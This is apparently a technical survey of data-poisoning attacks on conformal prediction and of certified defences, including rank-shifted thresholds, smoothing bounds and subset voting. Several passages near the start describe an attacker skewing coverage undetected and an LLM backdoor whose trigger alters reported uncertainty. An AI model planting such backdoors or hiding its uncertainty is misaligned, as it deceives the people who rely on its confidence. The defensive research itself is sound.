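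Coverage holds because the user calibrates after the model is poisoned. The poisoned model scores clean calibration examples and future cases in the same way. Any new mistakes therefore appear as high calibration scores about as often as they will appear in use, and the threshold rises to account for them. The attack passes the usual coverage check, which Li and colleagues present as an advantage over attacks on test inputs.

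Because the guarantee holds only on average, a poisoner can also make the sets miss more often in one class without lowering overall coverage. Li and colleagues say their method can produce this unequal coverage. Checking coverage and set size for each class would reveal it, if the user has enough clean examples in the attacked class.

It is less clear how much harm the main experiment shows, because a set that shrinks from two labels to the single correct one gives the user a better answer. But set size often serves as a signal. In the paper's example, a doctor uses it to decide which predictions need a closer look, and would not look closely at the attacker's chosen patients if the model appeared certain about them. That becomes dangerous when the set leaves out the true diagnosis, though the stealth conditions are meant to prevent this. The paper notes that the attack can be adapted to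 remove specific labels whether or not they are correct. That version would give a doctor much more reason to worry.

If a developer downloads one poisoned collection and splits it at random into training and calibration sets, though, about 2% of the calibration examples will be poisoned too, or about 20 in a set of 1000. Coverage is then no longer guaranteed to be unaffected, but the rank bound limits the average loss to about two percentage points, as long as the attacker didn't tailor the model to the genuine calibration examples.

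Full conformal prediction, an older variant, uses the same examples for fitting and calibration. Li and colleagues point out that altered examples would then break exchangeability directly, and that a coverage check would be more likely to reveal them. They avoid this by attacking a model that its owner fine-tunes from a known pre-trained one.

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) applies a similar idea to large language models. Fine-tuning a model on poisoned data with a specially designed loss plants a backdoor, so that a preset trigger in the input changes the model's uncertainty without making the model less useful. The attack needed 2,000 general multiple-choice questions. If a developer used such a model in a conformal predictor and calibrated it on questions without the trigger, the threshold would be right for ordinary questions but could be wrong for questions containing the trigger.

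### Attacks since 2024

Few studies examine attacks on calibration data. In its review of earlier research, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* names only the paper by Li and colleagues as an example of "emerging poisoning attacks", and that attack does not alter the calibration data. No new method for attacking calibration data seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and the newer attacks target test inputs.

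*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) perturbs an input to make its prediction set as large as possible, without knowing the user's threshold. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts a language model under pressure while it answers multiple-choice questions. Although the calibration data are clean, coverage falls to 47.4% in the group of questions the attack targets.

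That second paper also tested a remedy, recalibrating on questions answered under the same pressure. This restored average coverage to 90.0% and raised it to 83.9% in the targeted group. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the share of questions on which the system would act without asking a human fell to 3.6%, compared with 44.6% with no attack and clean calibration. The defender also has to know in advance which questions the attacker will choose. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the defender perturbs the calibration inputs, and coverage moves steadily in one direction as the perturbation gets stronger. In both cases the defender shifts the calibration scores, as a poisoner would, but in the opposite direction.

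Neither Zargarbashi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues describe a case in which somebody tampered with the calibration data of a system in use. Both ran their attacks on public benchmark images. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which industry practitioners named data poisoning as the threat that concerned them most, but this was about machine learning in general. Users seldom learn the true label of every case, so an attack that lowered coverage from 90% to 87% would be hard to notice in a deployed system. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

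## How can coverage be certified against a limited number of altered points?

A user who is confident that nobody altered more than k calibration examples can restore the coverage guarantee by raising the threshold. If an altered example could have any score, the user takes the observed score of rank m+k instead of rank m. With 1000 calibration examples, a 90% target and k = 10, the threshold is the 911th smallest score instead of the 901st. Coverage stays at or above 90% whatever the attacker did, and on clean data it is 91.0%.

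### The clean data are within k changes

The user can't see the clean data, but if the attacker altered at most k points, the clean data set is within k changes of the observed one. The user can therefore find the largest threshold that any such data set would produce, and use that. This certified threshold is at least as high as the clean one, because the clean data set is one of those considered.

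Let o(1) ≤ o(2) ≤ … ≤ o(n) be the observed scores in order. By the rank-shift bound, k changes cannot move the m-th smallest score above the score that had rank m+k before the changes. Here the starting point is the observed list, and the changes are the ones that undo the attack, so

s(m) ≤ o(m+k).

On clean data, the score S of the test case's true label is at or below s(m) with probability at least 1−α. Whenever that happens, S is also at or below o(m+k), so the prediction set contains the true label. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α.

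In the example with nine animal photographs, the attacker changed the highest score from 0.88 to 0.02, and the threshold dropped from 0.65 to 0.48. A user who allows for one altered example takes the ninth smallest observed score, 0.65, as the threshold, and the new photograph gets {cat, fox} again. On the unaltered data, the same rule would have given a threshold of 0.88, which still produces {cat, fox} because "dog" scored 0.89.

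Taking rank m+k is the same as running ordinary split conformal prediction with a target of 1−α + k/(n+1), so it needs no new software. No lower rank guarantees 1−α coverage against arbitrary changes to k scores. With rank r, an attacker could bring the threshold down to s(r−k) by lowering the k highest scores. If there are no ties, coverage would be (r−k)/(n+1), which is below 1−α unless r is at least m+k.

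This protection makes prediction sets larger even if there was no attack. In the regression example with normally distributed errors, certifying against ten changes makes the intervals 3% longer, and certifying against fifty makes them 19% longer, the same increase that an attack raising fifty scores would cause.

### When each change has a limit

If the attacker can make only faint changes to an image, its clean score cannot be far above the observed one, and a lower threshold may be safe. Zargarbashi and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem, in what they present as the first conformal method to guarantee coverage under poisoning. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the observed input and label of example i. With high scores meaning a bad fit, the problem for feature poisoning is:

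maximise the m-th smallest of s(z₁, y₁), …, s(zₙ, yₙ),
where each zᵢ is within distance r of xᵢ, and zᵢ differs from xᵢ for at most k examples.

For label poisoning it is:

maximise the m-th smallest of s(x₁, z₁), …, s(xₙ, zₙ),
where each zᵢ can be any label, and zᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most k examples.

The clean data satisfy the constraints in both problems, so the maximum is at least the clean threshold, and coverage follows as before. The user searches around the observed inputs rather than the clean ones. A limit on distance stays the same in this search because distance is symmetric. For binary data, the user has to swap the limits on added and deleted bits, because if an attacker can add five bits and delete two, restoring the clean input can require deleting five and adding two.

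Nobody can exactly compute the highest score of a large neural network over a whole ball of images. But any upper bound on that maximum is also a safe threshold. An overestimate preserves coverage but makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

### Bounding a score by adding noise

Zargarbashi and colleagues get their upper limits from randomised smoothing, which their models already use to average scores over noisy copies of each image. If someone alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still mostly overlaps the original. The average score can therefore change only a little, however sensitive the network is to small perturbations.

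Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. If the average score for the observed image is p, then the average score for any image within distance r is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, the value in most of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the formula gives these limits:

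| Smoothed score of the observed image | Upper limit, r = 0.12 | Upper limit, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

These limits are loose because they use only the average. An average of 0.50 could come from a network that gives every noisy copy a score of 0.50, or from one that gives half of them 0 and the other half 1. Only the second network could reach an average of 0.68 at a distance of 0.12. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore also record the share of copies that score at or below each of several cut-off values. They bound how far each share can fall, then take the average of the worst distribution those bounds allow. If every copy scored 0.50, the limit would stay close to 0.50.

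For binary data, such as the word lists in a network of scientific papers, random bit flips replace Gaussian noise. Zeros and ones can have different flipping probabilities, so that the noise doesn't fill a mostly empty record with ones.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, train a network whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does, so they do not need to add noise. A score computed from such a network can rise by at most a known constant times r. This method takes far less computation, because each image needs one pass through the network instead of thousands, but it requires a specially built model. It does not protect against label flips, since a score can jump by any amount when the label changes.

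### Allowing for sampling error

Smoothing requires an average over infinitely many noisy copies, which a computer can only approximate. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) used smoothing against attacks on test inputs but did not correct for the approximation error. Zargarbashi and colleagues add two safety margins to each calibration score.

One margin allows for error in the upper limit, which the user estimates from noisy copies of the observed image. The other is needed because test scores are also estimates. A test score is therefore exchangeable with the estimated scores of the clean calibration images, not with their exact averages, and an estimated clean score can exceed its exact average by chance.

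Each margin is wide enough to fail with probability at most η/(2n), where η is a small number the user picks. There are two margins for each of n examples, so the chance that any fails is at most η. The user then aims for coverage of 1−α+η, which leaves at least 1−α after subtracting the chance of failure.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives the second margin. This margin is about 0.023 for 150 calibration examples, 10,000 noisy copies and η = 0.01. The paper's formula for this result divides by the number of calibration examples instead of the number of noisy copies. This appears to be a slip, because the paper's appendix states the inequality with the number of copies. The method for label poisoning uses no smoothing, so it needs no margins.

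### Two sorted lists instead of a solver

Zargarbashi and colleagues use these limits to write each problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program for features has two yes-or-no variables per example, as does the program that plans the attack. The program for labels has one for every combination of example and class, so 150 photographs and ten classes need 1,500 variables. They leave faster algorithms to future work.

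As with the attack, sorting is enough. Let hi_i be an upper limit on the clean score of example i, given what the user observes. For feature poisoning it is the smoothing limit, with its margins. For label poisoning it is the highest score that any label would give the input. If the attacker could change both, hi_i has to cover both. The certified threshold is

min( o(m+k), hi(m) ),

where hi(m) is the m-th smallest of the values hi_1, …, hi_n.

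The smaller of o(m+k) and the m-th smallest hi_i is a safe threshold because the clean threshold exceeds neither. The first bound was already shown. The second holds because each clean score is at most its own hi_i, so the m-th smallest clean score, which is the clean threshold, is at most the m-th smallest hi_i.

The formula is also the exact maximum when the scores can range up to the values hi_i. The proof is the same counting argument that gave the attacker's lowest threshold, with observed scores in place of clean ones and the directions reversed.

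For example, take nine calibration examples with α = 0.4, so that m = 6:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible clean score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The ordinary threshold is 0.45. For k = 2, the eighth smallest observed score is 0.75 and the sixth smallest value in the bottom row is 0.65, so the certified threshold is 0.65. A clean data set with that threshold exists, because the sixth smallest clean score would be 0.65 if examples 6 and 7 originally scored 0.70 and 0.65, respectively.

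Neither Zargarbashi and colleagues nor Massena and colleagues state this formula, though both come close. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that if the attacker can alter every example, setting each score to its limit solves the problem, which gives hi(m). Massena and colleagues certify thresholds against altered calibration images with a short routine that sorts the scores and repeatedly shifts the one at the threshold. In their networks, every score can rise by the same amount c, so the formula reduces to the smaller of o(m+k) and o(m) + c.

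If k is small, o(m+k) is usually the smaller value in the formula, and it doesn't depend on the radius, the noise or the network. A user worried about a handful of altered examples can therefore take rank m+k with any score and skip the 10,000 noisy copies. Smoothing is useful when an attacker could have slightly altered a large share of the images.

### What the protection cost

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the certified threshold against label flips on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the clean coverage that rank m+k would give with 100 calibration examples, the smallest number in the paper's stated range.

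| Flips allowed for | Average set size, clean data | Coverage, clean data | Coverage after the attack | Rank m+k on clean data, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.916 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.921 |

The attack lowered coverage to the target but not below it, as the proof guarantees. The resulting coverage is within half a percentage point of what the rank arithmetic predicts, whereas the paper's figures for unprotected sets fell by more than one or two flips should allow. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that protection against label flips comes "almost for free" when k is small. The sets grew by 12% for one flip and 15% for two, which seems reasonable for the added protection, though one or two flips is a very small budget.

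For altered images, the paper reports results with and without the margins for sampling error:

| Radius | Images the attacker can alter | Coverage | Average set size | Set size without the margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 94.6% | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| 0.12 | all | 97.7% | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 94.0% | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | all | 99.6% | 7.32 | 4.48 |

When three images are altered, the margins and the radius have little effect, as expected if o(m+k) sets the threshold. When all images can be altered, hi(m) sets the threshold, and the margins alone increase the average prediction set at radius 0.25 from 4.48 to 7.32 of the ten labels, which is too large to be of much use.

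The rows for three images show smaller sets at a larger radius. This can't happen on the same data, so the rows probably come from different random draws. With 100 calibration examples, three extra ranks raise clean coverage to at most 93.1%, but the table shows 94.0% to 94.6%.

Massena and colleagues used a much larger calibration set of 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with a network that classified 72.6% of images correctly. At a radius of 0.25, the average set size was 2.07 when allowing for 6 altered images. Allowing for 50, about 1% of the calibration set, increased it by only 6%, to 2.19. Coverage was then 90.9%, close to the 91.1% that rank arithmetic gives for a 90% target.

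### How large a budget the data can support

Rank m+k exists only if m+k is at most n. In the running example m is 901, so the user can allow for at most 99 altered examples. At k = 100 the certified threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label.

The practical limit is about half that, because the attacker may raise scores instead of lowering them. The user has already moved the threshold up k ranks, and k raised scores move it up another k, to clean rank m+2k. This is rank 999 of 1000 for k = 49 but 1001 for k = 50, so at k = 50 an attacker can make the threshold infinite by altering no more than k points. An attacker must alter 100 points to do this to an unprotected user, but only 100−k if the user certifies against k.

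| Calibration examples n | Largest k with a finite threshold on clean data | Largest k for which an attacker cannot make it infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 499 |

These limits are for a 90% target. In general, they are roughly α and α/2 of the calibration set, so for a 99% target with 1000 examples, the largest k is 9, or 4 if the attacker can raise scores. The prediction sets become large well before k reaches the limit. In the regression example, certifying against 40 changes makes the intervals 14% longer on clean data and 41% longer if an attacker raises 40 scores.

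If the attacker can make only small changes to inputs, the threshold can stay finite for any k, because it never exceeds hi(m). The observed image is at most r from the clean one, but the user's limit allows for a further change of r from the observed image. An attacker who raises scores can therefore push the threshold as high as a change of 2r from the clean image would allow.

*Partial Causal Structure Learning for Valid Selective Conformal Inference under Interventions* (2026) reports the same shortage of data without an attacker. Its method corrects for contaminated calibration data by lowering the miscoverage level. With about 40 calibration points from a gene-perturbation dataset, the corrected level was so low that the intervals became infinite. Larger calibration sets with the same contamination made them finite again, but these sets were resampled from the same residuals, so they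 show only how the correction depends on sample size and add no new evidence about the data. In simulations with about 120 points, the intervals stayed finite even at a contamination level of 0.70, but only because the procedure never let the corrected level fall below 0.01, where a finite threshold needs at least 99 points.

Separate thresholds for each class tolerate far fewer altered points than a single threshold. In the earlier example of 20 classes with 50 calibration examples each, suppose an attacker can change the scores of any five examples to any values but can't change their labels. All five could be in the same class, and the user doesn't know which, so every class needs rank 46 + 5 = 51. Each class has only 50 scores, so all 20 thresholds are infinite. A single threshold for all 1000 examples would need only rank 906, and clean coverage would be 90.5%.

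The certificate is for average coverage, so an attack can still change individual prediction sets. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* protects individual sets by voting over subsets of the calibration data.

### Choosing k, and choosing it too small

Since k has to come from outside the data, the best evidence is usually a record of who handled the examples. If no annotator labelled more than 15 of the 1000 examples, k = 15 is enough to guard against one dishonest annotator, and k = 30 is enough for two who cooperate.

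When the user knows which examples are suspect, dropping them gives smaller prediction sets than certifying against them. Suppose one contractor labelled 40 of the 1000 examples and the user no longer trusts any of them. Certifying against 40 changes gives coverage of 94.0% on clean data, with correspondingly larger sets, while calibrating on the other 960 examples gives 90.0%. Dropping the contractor's examples works if they were chosen at random, so that the rest still resemble the test cases.

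Rechecking a random sample can also supply a value for k. If a trusted person rechecks 200 of the 1000 labels and finds none altered, the user can be 99% confident that at most 20 of the 1000 are. The 1% of cases where this bound is wrong lower the guarantee by at most one percentage point on average, which the user can cover by aiming for 91% before adding the 20 ranks. The threshold is then the 931st smallest score, and clean coverage is 93.0%. If the recheck finds altered labels, k has to be larger.

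The sample should be random, because an attacker who wants to lower the threshold leaves the altered examples among those the model fits well, while people looking for bad labels tend to start with those it fits worst. Rechecking labels also won't reveal faint changes to images. Finding those requires comparing the images with the original files.

Setting k somewhat too low reduces the guaranteed coverage by a limited amount. If the attacker altered K examples and the user allowed for only k, the threshold o(m+k) is at least s(m+k−K), so coverage is at least (m+k−K)/(n+1). In the running example, a user who allows for 10 changes when there were 30 is guaranteed coverage of at least 88.0%, compared with 87.0% without the allowance.

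A wrong radius can be worse. If v clean scores are above their supposed limits, hi(m) is still at least s(m−v), so each violation lowers the guaranteed rank by at most one. But an attacker who altered all 1000 images slightly more than the user assumed could cause hundreds of violations at once. A user who is unsure about the radius but confident about k should use o(m+k) alone, which doesn't depend on the radius.

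### Reporting a lower bound on coverage instead

Some users would rather keep their small prediction sets and state how much coverage an attack could have removed. They can leave the threshold at rank m and report the lower bound on coverage, (m−k)/(n+1), for several values of k. Readers can then decide which k they find plausible.

This floor may be too pessimistic for attackers who can change inputs only slightly, but computing a better one from the calibration scores and their limits can give an invalid bound. Massena and colleagues found this mistake in two earlier bounds for attacks on test inputs, a theorem by Gendler and colleagues and part of a result by Zargarbashi and colleagues. In both, the user computes the bound from the same calibration data that set the threshold. Average coverage is a fixed number, while a bound computed this way changes with each draw of the data, so on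 some draws it can be higher than the coverage it is supposed to bound from below. The floor (m−k)/(n+1) avoids this problem because the user fixes k without looking at the scores, and the certified threshold avoids it because it rests on an inequality that holds for every draw.

The correction by Massena and colleagues uses a separate evaluation set. The user counts how many evaluation examples the prediction sets would still cover after the worst attack, then subtracts an allowance for chance based on the binomial distribution. The bound holds for attacks of every strength at once, with a probability the user chooses. Their experiments used 3,000 calibration images, 5,000 evaluation images and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The proof in the appendix has a term that the main theorem omits, but it is only 0.02 percentage points with 5,000 images.

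When calibration data may be poisoned, the user can measure coverage on an evaluation set without knowing k or the radius, but that set has to be clean. If the prediction sets cover 90 of 100 trusted examples, coverage is at least about 84% with 95% confidence. If they cover 900 of 1000, it is at least about 88%. Since the user could also calibrate on the trusted examples, this check is most useful for a threshold that somebody else has set.

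## Can splitting the calibration data and voting protect each prediction set?

A certified threshold keeps average coverage at the target, but an attacker can still change the prediction set for one patient or photograph. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (ICLR 2025), Yan Scholten and Stephan Günnemann split the calibration data into subsets, build a prediction set from each, and keep the labels that enough of the sets contain. If a label appears in many more sets than required, a few altered examples cannot remove it. The method protects individual sets, but its proof of coverage on clean data has a gap. Against a few scattered changes, an ordinary threshold computed from all the data appears to protect more sets.

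### Splitting by content and counting votes

The user assigns each calibration example to a subset using only its input. For images, Scholten and Günnemann add up the pixel values, divide by the number of subsets and use the remainder. With ten subsets, an image whose pixel values add up to 391,204 goes into subset 4. If the user split by position in the file instead, one example inserted at the top would move every later example into a different subset.

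The remainder should be unrelated to what the image shows, or a subset would not resemble the test cases. This is a safe assumption for pixel sums, but it would fail for records with a few yes-or-no features, where the sum is just the number of yes answers. Such data need a better mixing function.

Each subset then goes through ordinary split conformal prediction at the same α, which gives g thresholds and g prediction sets for g subsets. Each set that contains a label counts as one vote for it. The label enters the final set if it has more than c votes, where c is the largest whole number for which

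P( Bin(g, 1−α) ≤ c ) ≤ α,

and Bin(g, 1−α) is the number of successes in g independent trials that each succeed with probability 1−α. For ten subsets and α = 0.1, the probability of seven or fewer successes is 7.0% and the probability of eight or fewer is 26.4%. So c is 7, and a label needs eight votes.

Suppose the running example's 1000 calibration examples fall into ten subsets of 100, with thresholds 0.60, 0.63, 0.66, 0.67, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.83. A new photograph gives these votes:

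| Label | Model's probability | Score | Votes | In the final set? | Votes that must change to reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.42 | 0.58 | 10 | yes | 3 |
| fox | 0.38 | 0.62 | 9 | yes | 2 |
| dog | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 | no | 7 |
| rabbit | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | no | 8 |

### From the vote margin to a certificate

An attacker who touches k subsets can change at most k votes for any label. A prediction set is therefore coverage reliable, meaning that the attacker cannot remove a label from it, if

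(fewest votes of any label in the set) − k > c.

It is size reliable, meaning that the attacker cannot add a label, if

(most votes of any label outside the set) + k ≤ c.

In the example, the set {cat, fox} is coverage reliable for k = 1, because fox would still have eight votes. It is size reliable up to k = 6, because dog would then have only seven votes.

Inserting or deleting an example affects one subset, and so does flipping a label, because the remainder depends only on the input. Replacing an image can affect two subsets, because the new image may have a different remainder, so a replacement counts as two changes toward the budget. One replaced image might therefore remove "fox" from the set above, though one flipped label cannot. Even a faint change to the pixels can alter the sum, so it counts the same in the certificate as a completely new image.

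Scholten and Günnemann start from clean data and work out what an attack could do. A user whose data may already be poisoned has to work back from the votes to what the clean data would have given. Suppose the votes in the table come from such data and at most one example has changed. Fox has nine votes, so it had at least eight on the clean data, and the attacker did not add it. Dog has one vote, so it had at most two, and the attacker did not remove it. A wide margin therefore shows that a label in the set was not added by the attacker, or that a label outside it was not removed.

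### Why clean coverage can fall below the target

Scholten and Günnemann state that the final set keeps coverage of at least 1−α on clean data. Each of the ten sets contains the true label with probability at least 90%. The subsets share no examples, so the proof treats the ten events as independent. Under that assumption, the true label would get fewer than eight votes at most 7.0% of the time, and coverage would be at least 93.0%.

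The ten sets do not miss the true label independently, however, because they all concern the same test case. When the model is badly wrong about a photograph, the true label has a high score and all ten sets tend to miss it together. If the subsets were very large, the ten thresholds would be nearly equal and the sets would almost always agree, so coverage would be close to 90% however many votes the rule required.

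The binomial cut-off comes from Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*. They say the result needs a fixed target, such as an unknown constant. They note that independence fails when the target is random, as a test label is, even if the sets come from separate data. Scholten and Günnemann correct an off-by-one error in that paper's cut-off but omit this condition.

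Clean coverage can still be calculated because every subset uses the same model and score. A label has at least eight votes exactly when its score is at or below the third smallest of the ten thresholds, which is 0.66 in the example. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) introduced thresholds of this kind for calibration data held by separate parties, and showed that, for independent draws without ties, coverage depends only on the number of subsets, their size and the two ranks used.

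The exact formula is slow to compute, but *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2024) gives tight bounds. Under these bounds, clean coverage with ten subsets of 100 and eight required votes is between 88.1% and 88.6%. It is below 90% because the third smallest of ten noisy thresholds is usually too low.

The same bounds suggest that requiring only five votes would fix this. The threshold is then the sixth smallest of the ten, and clean coverage is between 90.5% and 90.9%. A label with all ten votes stays in the set after losing up to five votes instead of two, but a label with no votes stays out after gaining only up to four votes instead of seven.

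If the sets came from different models or scores, the guarantees would be much weaker. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a simple majority vote over any sets with 1−α coverage has coverage of at least 1−2α. *Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values*, by Wong, Prinster and colleagues, describes 1−2α as the typical worst-case coverage after merging. The general bound from Gasparin and Ramdas is only 66.7% for the stricter rule of eight votes out of ten.

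*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) also finds the independence assumption restrictive. It merges the prediction sets for several inputs with the same label, and it replaces the usual cut-off of half the votes with one from a beta-binomial distribution to account for the calibration data the sets share.

### What the image experiments found

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They calibrated on 1,000 held-out images and tested on 9,000, with a 90% coverage target. They trained five copies of each classifier and tested each copy on five random calibration splits.

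With 22 subsets on CIFAR-10, clean coverage was 90.2% and the average set contained 0.94 labels. When an attacker could make four changes to the calibration data, over 93% of the prediction sets were certified against losing a label. With 15 changes, over 87% were certified against gaining a label.

With 22 subsets, a label needs 18 votes, so a label with all 22 can lose four and stay in the set. The certificate can therefore handle at most four changes, and at five no set that contains a label would qualify. Some of the 93% are probably empty sets. The average size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets were empty, and an empty set counts as coverage reliable because it has no label to lose.

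The measured coverage is higher than the 88.1% to 88.5% that the bounds give for 22 equal subsets of 45. Rounding may explain the difference. Under the usual definition of a quantile, the paper's formula gives a threshold one rank higher in each subset than the standard rule does, which would raise coverage to about 91%. With ten subsets of 100, the extra rank brings coverage only to between 89.2% and 89.7%. In a further check with 100 repetitions, coverage for 10 and 20 subsets was concentrated around 90%.

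The sets did not grow much. The average size stayed below one label on CIFAR-10 with up to 40 subsets, and below four on CIFAR-100 with up to 26. Computing the certificates took less than a second. The certificate needs a deterministic score, which rules out the random fraction in APS. Scholten and Günnemann replace it with a pseudorandom number computed from the image's pixels.

### Voting models as a defence for training data

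The same idea can limit the influence of each training example. The user splits the training data by remainder, trains a separate classifier on each part, and records what share of the classifiers choose each label. A softmax of these shares replaces the model's probabilities in the score. Inserting, deleting or relabelling one training example can change only one classifier, so with 100 classifiers it moves each share by at most one percentage point.

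Certifying a set is harder when the training data may be poisoned, because the poisoning affects both the calibration scores and the test scores. The user computes the highest and lowest each score could be if k classifiers changed their votes, and from these the highest and lowest possible threshold. The set is coverage reliable if its weakest label would stay in the set in the worst case, and size reliable if the strongest label outside it would stay out in the worst case.

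| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Clean coverage | Average set size | Changes allowed | Sets certified against losing a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 calibration subsets | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 calibration | over 93% |
| 100 training parts | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 training | over 34% |
| 100 training parts, 40 calibration subsets | 92% | 3.41 | 3 training and 3 calibration | over 31% |

The prediction sets are larger mainly because each classifier is trained on little data. On CIFAR-100, classifiers trained on a tenth of the data were right about 30% of the time, compared with at least 70% for one trained on all of it, and the average set contained more than 42 of the 100 labels. With 100 parts, starting from models already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, reduced the average from 43 labels to 18, but the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data. Training a hundred small classifiers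 on CIFAR-10 took 2.4 hours, about as long as the 2.6 hours for one full classifier.

Scholten and Günnemann's theorems cover only poisoned training and calibration data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* describes their method as also protecting against altered test inputs, which they do not claim. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have extended the voting certificate.

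### The price of small subsets

Using more subsets forces an attacker to corrupt more of them, but leaves fewer examples in each. A subset needs at least nine examples to give a finite threshold at a 90% coverage target and 99 at a 99% target, so 1000 calibration examples allow at most ten subsets at 99%.

| Subsets of 1000 examples | Average size | Votes needed at a 90% target | Changes that a label with every vote survives |
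|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| 22 | 45 | 18 | 4 |
| 40 | 25 | 34 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 86 | 14 |

Smaller subsets also have noisier thresholds. The standard deviation of coverage is about 0.01 with 1000 calibration examples, 0.03 with 100 and 0.04 with 45. As the thresholds spread out, more labels have scores between the lowest and highest thresholds, and these labels get split votes with small margins.

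Splitting by remainder also makes the subsets uneven. With 40 subsets averaging 25 examples, the smallest will typically have about 14. Scholten and Günnemann require the smallest subset to have at least nine examples left after k deletions, so k could be at most five in this case. They report that, because of this requirement, protection against added labels weakens again when there are too many subsets. The user can avoid the requirement by giving an undersized subset an infinite threshold. That subset then votes for every label, but it is still only one subset, and the vote count already allows for it.

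### Stable sets and average coverage

A set certified as stable can still be wrong. If the ten sets agree on "cat" and the photograph shows a fox, the final set is stable but wrong. Average coverage of 90% also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage among the certified sets. These are probably easier cases, on which the model does better than average, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

Stability gives a lower bound on average coverage after an attack. If at least 93% of sets cannot lose a label, coverage can drop by at most seven points, from 90.2% to 83.2% in the CIFAR-10 experiment. This bound is weak compared with that of an ordinary threshold computed from 1000 calibration examples, which keeps coverage at 89.6% or higher after four changes.

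The certified threshold o(m+k) is never below the clean threshold s(m), so the certified set for any input contains every label that ordinary conformal prediction on clean data would have included. An attacker can still remove the set's other labels or add new ones.

The rank bound also gives stability certificates without splitting the calibration data. After any mix of k insertions, deletions and replacements, a label that scores at or below s(m−k) cannot leave the set, and one that scores above s(m+k) cannot enter it. With 1000 examples and four changes, the true label is in the set but at risk of removal only if it scores between the 897th and the 901st calibration score, which happens in about 0.4% of cases. With 22 subsets of 45 examples, it is at risk when it scores between the lowest and the fifth lowest threshold, which happens in roughly 5% to 7% of cases. Wrong labels that score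 in these ranges increase both figures by an amount that depends on the model. Scholten and Günnemann do not make this comparison.

Part of the difference arises because the voting certificate counts a subset's vote as lost after any change to its data, although one change moves the subset's threshold by at most one rank. Suppose six of a subset's scores lie between the label's score and the threshold, counting the threshold itself. It then takes six changes to remove that vote. If this held in all ten subsets of the earlier example, removing "cat" would take 18 changes instead of the three counted in the certificate. A user could get a stronger certificate by finding how many changes each vote takes to remove and adding up the smallest of these numbers.

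Voting has a clearer advantage when the bad examples come from a few sources. Suppose ten annotators each label a random hundred of the 1000 photographs, and the user makes each annotator's work one subset. A dishonest annotator can change all hundred labels and still affect only one vote. Two such annotators could not remove a label that has all ten votes under the eight-vote rule, and five could not remove it under the five-vote rule. A certified threshold would have to allow for 100 changes to guard against even one of them, and that would make it infinite. Splitting by pixel sums loses this advantage because it spreads each annotator's work over all the subsets.

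## What if the contamination falls at random?

Coverage falls much less when calibration examples are corrupted at random than when an attacker chooses which ones to corrupt. With a 90% target, random contamination of 5% of the calibration data lowers coverage to 89.5% at worst, whatever the bad examples look like. An attacker who chooses which 5% to replace can lower it to 85.0%.

The random case is Huber contamination, in which each calibration example is contaminated independently with probability ε. The user doesn't know which examples are contaminated, and the test example is clean.

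### Coverage at the contaminated threshold

Let T be the threshold computed from the contaminated data. Imagine an extra case that arises in the same way as the calibration examples, so that it too is bad with probability ε. This case is exchangeable with the calibration examples, and its score is therefore at or below T with probability at least 1−α. Let C be the coverage for clean test cases, and F2 the chance that a score from the contaminating distribution is at or below T. Then

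(1−ε)·C + ε·F2 ≥ 1−α,

which gives

C ≥ (1−α−ε·F2) / (1−ε).

If no scores tie, this becomes an equality once m/(n+1) replaces 1−α.

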